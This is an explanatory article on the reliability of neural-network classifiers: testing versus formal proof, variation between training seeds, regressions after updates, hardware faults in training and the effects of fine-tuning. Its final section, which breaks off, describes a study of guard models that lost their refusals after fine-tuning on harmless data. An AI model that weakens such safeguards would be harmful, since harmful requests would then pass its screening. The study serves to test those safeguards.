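# Assessing the reliability of classifiers whose behaviour varies with training details: testing and formal verification

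## What would it mean to show that a classifier is reliable?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Email services use classifiers to separate junk from ordinary mail, and antivirus companies use them to pick out malicious apps. A learning algorithm derives the rules of a modern classifier from examples that people have labelled, and the finished classifier then labels inputs that nobody has looked at. Its owners want to know beforehand how often it will mislabel these inputs and whether any of the mistakes will be serious.

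Most modern classifiers are neural networks. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes such a network as a stack of layers. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple function to the results. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. The weights stay fixed after training, so the trained network is an ordinary, though very large, mathematical function.

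Training sets a model's weights. It usually starts with random weights and goes through the labelled examples in random order, adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce errors. A random seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Everything else that defines the run (data, architecture, settings) makes up the training recipe. Running the same recipe with two different seeds gives two different sets of weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) ran one recipe for the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, which helps explain why most people train a model once and use the result. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset.

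Developers check a classifier on a held-out set of labelled examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. The share of these that the classifier gets wrong is an estimate of its failure rate, the probability that it errs on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a held-out test as a kind of contract about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution as the training data. If the classifier is used on inputs from a different distribution, a situation called distribution shift, the contract no longer applies.

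Suppose a company that runs a messaging service uses a filter to label each message harmful or harmless. The company tests the filter on 10,000 held-out messages and finds 100 errors, a failure rate of about 1%. Because language and users change, every month the company either retrains the filter from scratch on newer data or fine-tunes the existing one. Is the filter reliable?

The standard definition of reliability is an item's ability to do its job without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes this definition from an international technical specification. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) takes an older engineering definition from the IEEE, which makes reliability a probability of failure-free operation. Both definitions require the user to state what the item is, what counts as a failure, and which conditions apply.

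"Failure" also needs a careful definition. If 100 of the 10,000 test messages are harmful, a filter that labels every message harmless has the same 1% failure rate as the company's filter, but it is worthless because it catches no harmful messages. This is why NIST wants accuracy measurements to consider false positives and false negatives separately. The item, however, is the blank that causes the most confusion.

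### Three claims about one filter

When the company announces that its filter is reliable, it could mean any of these:

1. These weights are reliable. The particular model now running on the servers will do its job.
2. This recipe yields reliable models. Anyone who runs the same training again, with another seed, will get a good filter.
3. The next version will be reliable. Next month's filter will do its job too.

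Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two products to explain the difference between a claim about weights and a claim about a recipe. One company trains a single classifier for blood cells and sells it inside an instrument, so what matters is the accuracy of that classifier. Another company sells a mail program that keeps relearning its junk filter from the messages each user flags. This company ships a learning algorithm, and it will never see most of the classifiers that the algorithm produces. The messaging filter falls between the two, because its company keeps the weights frozen for a month, as in the blood-cell instrument, and then replaces them.

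The 10,000-message test is evidence about one set of weights, because the company ran it on one model trained from one seed. Another run of the same training procedure might reach the same 1% on held-out messages and still behave differently on messages unlike them, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. Sellam and colleagues raise the same problem in research on BERT, where a finding about one set of weights, which they call the artifact, may not hold for the procedure that produced it. They recommend training with many seeds, averaging the results, and reporting an error estimate that accounts for the choice of both seeds and test examples.

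Good evidence about the recipe is also not enough to show that a particular set of weights is reliable. Suppose the company trains 25 filters, of which 24 have a failure rate of 1% and one has a failure rate of 11%. The average is only 1.4%, but if the company deploys the bad filter, its users face the 11% rate. An anomaly such as a batch of corrupted labels or a hardware fault can spoil a single training run this way, and the record of earlier, healthy runs will not show it.

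The claim about the next version is the hardest to support, because that version does not exist yet. Next month's filter will be trained on different data, so strictly speaking it comes from a different recipe. A better overall score is only limited reassurance, because it does not show whether the new filter makes errors that the old one did not. Suppose the March filter classifies 9,900 of the 10,000 messages correctly and the April filter classifies 9,920 correctly on the same set. The April filter may have corrected 20 of the old errors and introduced none, or it may have corrected all 100 and introduced 80 others on messages that the March filter handled correctly.

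A negative flip is an example that one version of a classifier gets right and the next gets wrong. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated several malware detectors step by step on newer apps and compared each version with the one before. Up to 3–6% of the malware that a detector had caught before an update got past it afterwards. They also point out that accuracy can hide these flips, because the change in accuracy is the share of examples fixed minus the share broken. The flips still matter to an antivirus company even when accuracy improves, since an attacker can reuse an old malicious app that the updated detector no longer catches.

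Message filters also change while people are relying on them. Perspective API is a commercial service that many researchers have used to measure the toxicity of text. It closes on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took about 100,000 short texts that the service had scored by 2020 and rescored them with it in February 2023. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Some of the updates in between seem to have been unannounced. The newer labels may well be better, but the experiment had no independent set of correct labels to compare them with. Either way, anyone who relied in 2023 on a check of the 2020 version was relying on a check of a different classifier.

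### For these inputs, or for all inputs in this set

Claims of reliability also differ in the kind of evidence that supports them. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, define testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects. They define verification as giving a convincing argument that the system will behave properly across a wide variety of situations. Formal verification is stricter and requires a mathematical proof.

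*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the verification problem as deciding whether ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X, where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and ψ is a property of the output. In practice, a verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. If it can show that none exists, the property is proved for every input in X. A test, by contrast, evaluates f at particular values of x and compares the results with the right answers.

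Bollig gives an example, small enough to work through by hand, of how a guess based on a few tests can fail. The network takes two numbers, has three units in its middle layer, and returns one number. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Most people would guess from these results that it computes the larger input, with a small error. But for −5 and −3, all three middle units output zero, so the network returns its final constant, 0.07, instead of roughly −3. The test results were correct, but they covered only three pairs of positive numbers, and the guess went beyond them.

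A proof can cover infinitely many pairs at once. With ReLU, each middle unit is either on or off, and for each combination of on and off units the network reduces to a linear formula. Working through the combinations shows that for every pair of numbers between 0 and 10, the output is within 0.86 of the larger one. The guarantee does not cover pairs outside that range, such as −5 and −3.

Goodfellow and Papernot quote Edsger Dijkstra's saying, well known among computer scientists, that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra knew of an exception. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them can prove it correct. This does not help the messaging company much, because there are about 10^143 possible 100-character messages even with only 26 letters and a space.

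The weakness of proofs is that somebody has to write the property down. Bollig puts the difficulty in terms of pictures of animals. A correct classifier labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but no one can state mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could would hardly need the neural network. The same goes for "harmful". What people can formalise is a narrower specification, made up, as Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, explain, of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. For the filter, the precondition might be that the message is one of 500 known threats with at most two letters changed, and the postcondition that the label is "harmful". (This is close to local robustness, the property that researchers have most often tried to prove.)

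A proof would cover all of those misspellings, including ones no tester would think of, but it would not cover threats outside the original 500. A filter that labelled every message harmful would also satisfy the specification, so the company would still need to test its filter on ordinary messages to find out whether it is useful. Tests rely on human judgement of each message in place of a definition of "harmful", which nobody can write.

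The proof would also apply only to f, that is, to one set of weights. Dolcetti and colleagues describe verification as a step that needs repeating only if the model changes. That is good for the blood-cell instrument, but the filter changes every month and would have to be verified again each time.

### Average failure and worst case

Goodfellow and Papernot argue that testing cannot give security guarantees because it supplies only a lower bound on failure. An engineer who finds n bad inputs knows that there are at least n, but would much rather know that there are at most n. This is right about the number of bad inputs that exist, but too pessimistic about the failure rate on a fixed distribution, which a random sample can bound from both sides with a stated confidence. For 100 errors in 10,000 random messages, the usual 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Dietterich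 treats estimating this rate as the easy case, which needs only a large separate test set.

So a test can estimate the average failure rate, which for many purposes is what people want to know. The expected number of failures is that rate times the number of uses, a relation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to language models. If the messaging service carries a million messages a day, a 1% failure rate means about 10,000 wrong labels a day. The company can then decide how many people it needs to handle complaints, or that 1% is too high.

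A classifier is reliable in the worst case if no input in a given set makes it fail, however rare that input is. A classifier can do very well on average and very badly by this standard. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) show a photograph that an image classifier labels a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, too small to notice, the classifier labels it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. They also report that AI agents trained to navigate mazes matched human performance on average but failed completely on some very simple mazes, which random sampling almost never found.

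Rare failures that occur without an attacker fall between these two. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers evaluate language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, then deploy them to answer billions a day, so a test can miss failures even without distribution shift. If one message in 100,000 triggers an especially bad error in the filter, a test on 10,000 messages has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a filter that handles a million messages a day will make that error about ten times a day.

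The evidence a user needs depends mostly on who chooses the inputs and how serious a single mistake would be. Goodfellow and Papernot hold that testing on naturally occurring inputs is enough for traditional applications, but that security requires verification on unusual ones. A laboratory classifying blood cells faces no adversary, so it probably wants a well-measured failure rate for each type of cell. In a system that steers aircraft away from collisions, a single failure may be unacceptable, so engineers have good reason to want a proof even when there is no attacker.

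The filter needs both an average failure rate and a guarantee about all inputs in a set. Most of its traffic comes from people who are not thinking about the filter, and for them the average is a fair summary. But a sender who wants to get a threat through will reword it until something works, then reuse that wording and pass it on to others. The failure rate on that sender's messages can approach 100% while the rate on the held-out set stays at 1%. Against this sender, the company would like a guarantee that no rewording of a threat gets through, but nobody knows how to specify the set of all such rewordings.

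## How much can two runs of the same training differ?

A training recipe limits what the finished classifier can be like, but it leaves a good deal open. Let F be all the classifiers that a network of a given design can become, one for each choice of weights. Let err(f) be the failure rate of a classifier f on the distribution that the training data came from, and let f₀ be a reference classifier that is accurate enough for the job. The near-optimal classifiers are then the set

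R(ε) = { f in F : err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε },

where ε is a difference too small to matter. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set this way, with err measured on a test set. Researchers call it the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. An underspecified recipe is one that can return many members of this set. The trouble starts when those classifiers differ in a way that users care about.

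Suppose most of the threats in the messaging company's training data contain a link. One run of the recipe might produce a filter that responds mainly to threatening wording, and another run a filter that responds mainly to links. Both get 1% of the held-out messages wrong, because the held-out threats contain links too, so the company can't tell from the test result which filter it has. If senders stop including links, only the second filter will miss most threats.

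*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that larger sets of near-optimal models do not always show more disagreement between the models' predictions. Finding out how much the choice of model matters therefore requires training several models and comparing them.

D'Amour and colleagues did this for several kinds of system. They ran each recipe many times, changing only the random seed, and compared the spread of scores on held-out data with the spread on stress tests, which each test a required behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 50 copies of a common image network, ResNet-50. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average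 fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. The wider spread was the new finding, since engineers had long known that accuracy drops on degraded images. This spread means that a developer who trains one model and checks it on clean photographs cannot tell how accurate that model is on pixelated ones.

A copy that did well on one kind of damage did not reliably do well on another. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) also reports that a larger model, pre-trained on far more data (300 million images), still showed a similar pattern when only its fine-tuning seed varied.

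D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The seed affected performance on the new camera more than the held-out results had suggested. For models that recognise skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy within groups of patients with different skin types varied. The researchers also compared 100 language classifiers built on BERT and found that the seed affected how much a classifier relied on correlations between gender and occupation.

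The researchers chose these systems, so the results show that the effect is widespread but not how often it is severe. It can be very large. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a 2026 study of speech recognition, six seeds of one recipe differed by 0.04 points in word error rate on held-out recordings, but by 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. Transcription is not classification, but the networks and training are much alike. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that changing the seed also changes the number of inputs on which a verifier can prove a network robust, by far more than it changes accuracy.

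### Is a lucky seed a better model?

Scores on ordinary held-out data also vary from seed to seed. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Most of the networks scored close to the average of 90.02%, but the worst scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%. Picard points out that a gap of that size between two methods is enough to get a paper published, yet here only the seed differed. Longer training did not narrow the spread. On ImageNet, where each run started from an already trained network, Picard still found gaps of around 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points among 50 seeds.

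A developer who trains with many seeds and keeps the highest-scoring classifier may not be getting a better one. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested whether some seeds give better classifiers, using 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks for each of four training lengths: 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, so the zero-epoch networks are untrained.) After 64 epochs, the highest- and lowest-scoring runs differed by 1.4 points, and the standard deviation was about 0.15 points. The test set has only 10,000 images, so scores would vary by chance even if every network were equally good.

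To work out how much of the spread is luck, Jordan looked at the images one at a time. For test image i, let εᵢ be the share of runs that get it wrong. Some images are so easy that εᵢ is 0, and others are so odd or so badly labelled that εᵢ is 1. These add nothing to the spread, because every run gets the same result on them. An image that half the runs get wrong adds the most. Now suppose that errors are independent, meaning that a run's error on one image makes an error on any other neither more nor less likely. A run's test result is then like tossing n biased coins, one per image, and the variance of its error rate is

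variance = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1−εᵢ).

The factor εᵢ(1−εᵢ) is the variance of one flip of a biased coin, and the factor 1/n² appears because the error rate is the number of errors divided by n.

Whether a network classified one test image correctly was nearly independent of whether it classified another correctly, even though the same network processed both. Of the 60,000 fully trained networks, 36.2% classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks should have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five pairs departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

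For networks trained for 64 epochs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points from test-set noise alone, and the measured one was 0.149. The difference between the two variances gives an estimate of how much the networks vary in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the whole distribution that the test images came from. That difference, 0.149² − 0.145², is about 0.0012, and its square root is about 0.034 points. Jordan gets 0.033 using unrounded figures and a tiny correction for sample size. Almost all of the apparent difference between fully trained networks was therefore noise from the test set. After only 4 epochs, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points against a predicted 0.22, which leaves an estimated 0.52 points of variation in true accuracy.

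This is why a seed that scores well by luck on one set of images has little advantage on another. Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and picked out the quarter of the 64-epoch runs that scored highest on the first half. On the second half, these runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. Their extra correct answers on the first half came from chance, which did not carry over to new images.

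For two-class classifiers whose true accuracy hardly varies, the variance of the test score is roughly the failure rate divided by 2n, so it can be estimated without a list of εᵢ. Jordan proves this for training recipes that are calibrated, so that, for instance, about 30% of the inputs that 30% of runs label harmful really are harmful. The formula closely fitted results on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10. For the message filter, with a 1% failure rate and 10,000 test messages, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, or seven messages. If the company trained its filter repeatedly, most of the copies would make between 86 and 114 errors on the same test set while being equally good, so shipping the copy with 86 errors would gain the company almost nothing.

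Two runs with equal failure rates can still fail on different inputs. Calibration also implies, as Jiang and colleagues showed, that two runs should disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Two copies of the message filter would then disagree on about 100 of the 10,000 messages. With only two classes, exactly one copy is wrong each time they disagree, so the second copy would fix around 50 of the first one's errors and make around 50 new ones. Changing the seed alone, with the same data, would therefore cause around 50 negative flips.

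Measured disagreement is often near this prediction. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with an error rate of 10%, and pairs of them disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. The prediction is only rough, since their ImageNet networks were wrong on 28% of images but disagreed on 20.7%. Even so, the ImageNet networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.10 percentage points, so two networks with nearly the same accuracy gave different labels to about one image in five.

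### How both results can be true

D'Amour's team found that runs differ in ways that matter, but Jordan found that they are nearly interchangeable. The results are compatible because Jordan's applies only to fully trained, stable runs on inputs like the training data. Jordan acknowledges these limits and measured variation outside them by training 1,000 networks on ImageNet with different seeds and estimating how much their true accuracy varied on five sets of images.

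| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own held-out photographs | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected later to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, artworks and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

Variation between runs is more than seven times as large on drawings as on ordinary photographs. Among any 50 runs, two will typically differ by more than a percentage point in true accuracy on drawings. A run that does well by luck on one kind of shifted input is not much more likely to do well on another. Accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was weakly correlated across runs, probably because both contain many sketches, but the other pairs of test sets showed practically no correlation.

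A quarter of a point is still small, and many companies could accept it. The spread on pixelated photographs was about ten times larger, too large for test-set noise to explain. With 50,000 images and 20% accuracy, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but D'Amour and colleagues measured 2.4. The noise is larger for small groups of patients, so a wide spread between seeds is weaker evidence there that the models really differ. The effect of the seed seems to depend heavily on the particular shift, so a company cannot apply a figure measured on drawings to reworded threats.

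To explain why seeds matter more on unfamiliar inputs, Jordan points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who studied logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer. A message filter of this kind might have one weight for each word. If a word never occurs in the training data, training leaves its weight near its random starting value. The weight hardly affects the held-out score, because the word is almost never in the held-out messages either. Once people start using the word, it pushes messages towards "harmful" in one run and towards "harmless" in another. Deep networks are more complicated, so this explanation of their behaviour is plausible but not established.

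Unstable training is the other exception. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller version. When training is this unstable, it makes sense to train several times and keep the model that does best on a validation set, because some of the models really are better.

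### One bit is enough

Summers and Dinneen tested whether a smaller difference in starting weights leads to a smaller difference between the trained models. They repeated a CIFAR-10 run exactly, with the same seed and data order, except that they changed one first-layer weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

After one epoch, the two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. After three epochs, one was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. Both finished training at about 90%, but they had become different classifiers. Over 100 runs, each with a single altered weight, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points, compared with 0.26 when all the sources of randomness varied at once. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images when only one weight was altered, and on 10.7% when all the sources of randomness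 varied.

Training amplifies tiny differences, so it hardly matters where they come from. Summers and Dinneen got about the same spread from changing only the starting weights, only the order of the data, or only the rounding, which can vary between runs because of the software that does the arithmetic on the chip. No seed controls this variation in rounding, so a developer who fixes every seed but leaves it switched on will still get a different model each time. Switching it off slowed their training by about 15%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation in loss, the error measure that training reduces, was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did, though with just five runs of each kind.

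Such small changes matter less in some settings. A linear model, which has no hidden layer, gave identical predictions after a one-bit change. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify with over 99% accuracy, a one-bit change produced only about half the usual disagreement. Jordan repeated the experiment by multiplying one weight by 1.001 and found that the effect depended on the length of training. After 128 epochs, the altered network disagreed with the unaltered one on 5.14% of images, almost the same as the 5.19% for two different seeds, but after short training the disagreement was clearly smaller.

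### What a held-out test catches when a run goes wrong

A training anomaly is an unintended departure of a run from its recipe. If changing one bit produces a different classifier, almost any anomaly does too. Often the new classifier is still of the kind the recipe normally produces, as if someone had picked another seed. An anomaly does damage when it takes the model outside that normal range, and a held-out test can reveal the damage only if it changes the total number of errors.

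Wrong training settings often have a visible effect on accuracy. When Jordan left out data augmentation (the random flips, shifts and cut-outs that make training images more varied), average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.4% to 87.5%, far outside the range of normal runs. The effect of doubling the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was harder to see and could not be detected from one run or even a handful. The standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy had grown fivefold.

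Whether a test reveals mislabelled training data depends on how many test messages the fault affects and who labelled them. Corrupted labels might produce the filter with an 11% failure rate, which would be easy to spot because it would make about 1,100 errors on the 10,000 test messages, while normal copies make 86 to 114. But suppose a faulty script marked every threat in one minority language as harmless, and the test set contains ten such threats with correct labels. The bad filter would make perhaps ten extra errors, well within the normal variation between copies. If the same script also labelled the test set, those ten mistakes would count as correct answers, and the score would show no extra errors.

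Duplicated data can make a score look better than it should. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 held-out messages are copies of training messages, and the filter gets all of them right because it has effectively memorised them. If it makes 100 errors on the other 8,000, the measured failure rate is 1%, but the rate on new messages is 1.25%. Duplicates found only in the training set give some messages extra weight, which shows up in the test score only if it causes errors on the held-out messages.

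Hardware faults are the anomaly with the best recent measurements, nearly all of them from language models. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of such faults, and trained the same models on them and on healthy machines. During pre-training, the loss was practically the same on both groups of machines, but the models' weights drifted steadily apart.

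They then fine-tuned a language model on each machine to answer multiple-choice questions, a classification task. On one set of questions, the model from a healthy machine scored 90.79%. Nearly all the models from faulty machines also scored around 90%, though some answered up to 6% of the questions differently from the healthy model. Changing the order of the data on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers, so these faults had no more effect than reordering the data. But one faulty machine produced a model that scored zero. Its loss had jumped near the end of the run, too late for training to recover. On other machines the loss jumped earlier, and the final models were fine.

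A held-out test catches the model that scored zero, if someone runs it on the final weights. The other models pass, which may be the right result, since they look like ordinary members of the near-optimal set. Their scores on these questions can't show whether they also behave like ordinary members under distribution shift.

Two experiments from 2026 show why some faults are hard to notice. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped chosen bits during the training of small language models, much more often than real faults occur. Computers store a number as a sign, some digits and an exponent that sets its scale. Flips in the sign or the digits had no noticeable effect on the loss. Some flips in the exponent raised it, and others produced invalid numbers that ruined the run. When the researchers targeted one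 type of calculation at a time, most faults left the loss close to normal, but every faulty run ended with different weights from the matching run without faults.

A fault that barely disturbs training when it occurs can still have a large effect later. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of two small language models. The effects of the errors that caused the largest immediate jumps in loss mostly faded as training continued. Errors in the calculations that set how much weight attention gives each earlier word barely changed the loss at first. Yet among faults in the forward pass, where the model computes its predictions, these errors left the largest change at the end of training. An engineer who watches the loss curve for sudden jumps would therefore tend to miss the faults with lasting effects.

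Repeating the calculation and comparing the results is the dependable way to find such faults. Ma and colleagues could attribute every difference to a fault because they had fixed the order of all operations, so that any two healthy machines gave results identical to the last bit. Without a fixed order, a faulty run and a healthy one differ about as much as two healthy ones do. Repeating everything doubles the computation, so Xia and colleagues repeat only the attention calculations whose faults are hard to detect and use checks that need less computation elsewhere. This adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Repetition doesn't reveal wrong labels or a wrong setting, because the second run contains the same mistake.

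## What does fine-tuning change in a classifier that was already checked?

Fine-tuning usually changes the checked classifier's weights only a little. The new model can still behave differently on inputs unrelated to the new data, because every input goes through the same weights.

A filter with three numbers is enough to show this. It scores each message and labels it harmful if the score is above zero. A link adds 1.5, the word "urgent" adds 1.0, and a constant subtracts 2.0. A scam with both a link and "urgent" scores 0.5, so the filter catches it. A delivery notice with only a link scores −0.5, so the filter correctly lets it through.

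Now suppose the company fine-tunes this filter on delivery notices labelled "harmless". The filter already classifies them correctly, but the usual training loss keeps falling as their score gets more negative, so training keeps lowering the score. It does this by reducing the link weight and the constant, the two numbers that determine a delivery notice's score, by equal amounts. Once each has dropped by 0.3, a delivery notice scores −1.1. The scam now scores 1.2 + 1.0 − 2.3 = −0.1, so the filter lets it through. The new data contained no scams, so the loss did not rise when the filter began to miss them.

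The same thing happens in a network with millions of weights. One small step of fine-tuning changes the score s(x) of any input x by about

Δs(x) ≈ −η ∇s(x) · ∇L,

where L is the average loss on the new examples and η is the size of the step. Each ∇ is a list with one entry per weight, which gives how fast the score or the loss changes as that weight changes. The score of an old input stays the same only if the product of the two lists is zero. Fine-tuning makes L small, but it does nothing to keep this product small for inputs outside the new data.

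### The same update on 278 equal models

The effect of an update also depends on the model it starts from. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this in an artificial world of 5,175 cities, where they knew all the right answers. In pretraining, the long first stage of training before fine-tuning, the models were trained on statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The training data didn't include the cities' coordinates, so the models had to learn something like a map to do well.

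Yang and Park pretrained one small transformer (the type of network behind language models) 278 times, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned every copy on a new task, estimating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning data, the four cities in each question were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The shifted test used questions that mixed cities from both groups. The models were estimating a number rather than choosing a class, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

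The final pretraining losses of all 278 models lay within a 5% band, but after fine-tuning, their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing at random would score 0.06, and models whose pretraining never related the two groups of cities reached at most 0.20. Of the 278 models, 216 scored about 0.20 or less, and only 15 scored 0.30 or more. These figures are each model's best score at any point during fine-tuning, so they somewhat overstate the models' accuracy.

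Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on new questions of the same kind as the fine-tuning data would have picked out the 15 good models. Only two of the 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, about as many as expected by chance. Accuracy on the new questions correlated with success on the mixed ones (r = 0.51), but the median model scored 0.89 on the new questions, and many models that scored that well failed on the mixed ones. Underspecification therefore also arises in fine-tuning, since two models can perform equally well before an update and on the update's own held-out set, yet differ on other inputs.

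Yang and Park also checked whether small differences in loss could explain the spread. They took 266 of the models back to the point where held-out loss first reached 0.960 ± 0.005 and fine-tuned them from there. Scores on the mixed questions still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. When they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models with ten seeds each, the choice of pretrained model accounted for 74% of the variance in scores.

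A developer also cannot rely on reusing the starting weights from a run that scored well. Yang and Park tested every combination of the starting weights and data orders from ten runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights.

### Copying the map

Yang and Park think the difference comes from each model's representation of the cities, meaning the numbers the network has computed for a city after its fifth layer. On their account, the seed determines what kind of representation a model forms in pretraining, and that representation determines what fine-tuning can achieve. A correlation between representations and scores would not prove this, so they changed the representations directly.

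First they fed the true coordinates of each city into the network during both stages of training. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a fixed but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The improvement therefore depended on the correct geometry, not just the extra input.

Then they copied a map from one model to another. They chose one of the three best models as the teacher and two poor models as recipients. Each recipient went through more pretraining on ordinary text with an added loss,

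‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖²,

where h(x) stands for the numbers after the fifth layer. This pulls the recipient's representation towards the teacher's. Fine-tuning followed, with the added loss still switched on. The recipients' scores on the mixed questions rose from 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.28 and 0.27. For comparison, Yang and Park trained the same two recipients to imitate the teacher's outputs instead. The recipients then agreed with the teacher on 83–84% of next characters, up from 81%, but their scores on the mixed questions stayed at 0.07.

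This is good evidence that the representation is a cause, because the recipients had the same fine-tuning data in every case, but it doesn't show that copying a good representation is enough. With the added loss switched off during fine-tuning, one recipient reached 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, and the other never exceeded 0.10. Even with the full procedure, the recipients scored well below the teacher. Yang and Park also didn't find a property of the representation that reliably identifies a good one. Their best predictor, which measures how well a simple linear formula can recover the answer from the untuned model, put seven of the 15 good models in its top tenth.

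The same method accidentally produced a more promising check. Limiting how fast a model's representation could change during fine-tuning stopped models with poor maps from learning even the ordinary questions. Accuracy on those questions then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 and predicted quite well which models would succeed on mixed questions, even though the test included no mixed questions.

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment outside the toy world, on two small models from Pythia, a family of public language models. Each model is available in ten versions that differ only in seed. The models learned invented facts about which city a person lives in and which country the city is in, and then had to name the person's country. The weakest seed of the 160-million-weight model scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 0.403 when it copied a deep layer of a stronger seed, and 0.256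 when the researchers held its own layer steady instead. Copying an early layer did no better than holding the layer steady. The effect therefore also appears outside the toy world, but these models are tiny by current standards and the task is still artificial.

Some evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 11 billion weights on each other's instruction data and measured 32 biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. However, the two base models differed in design and data as well as in seed, so the experiment does not isolate the seed's effect.

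### A guard model that stopped refusing

A guard model is a classifier that screens requests before they reach an AI system, and companies sometimes fine-tune one to suit a field such as medicine or law. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to label each output as a refusal, compliance or ambiguous.

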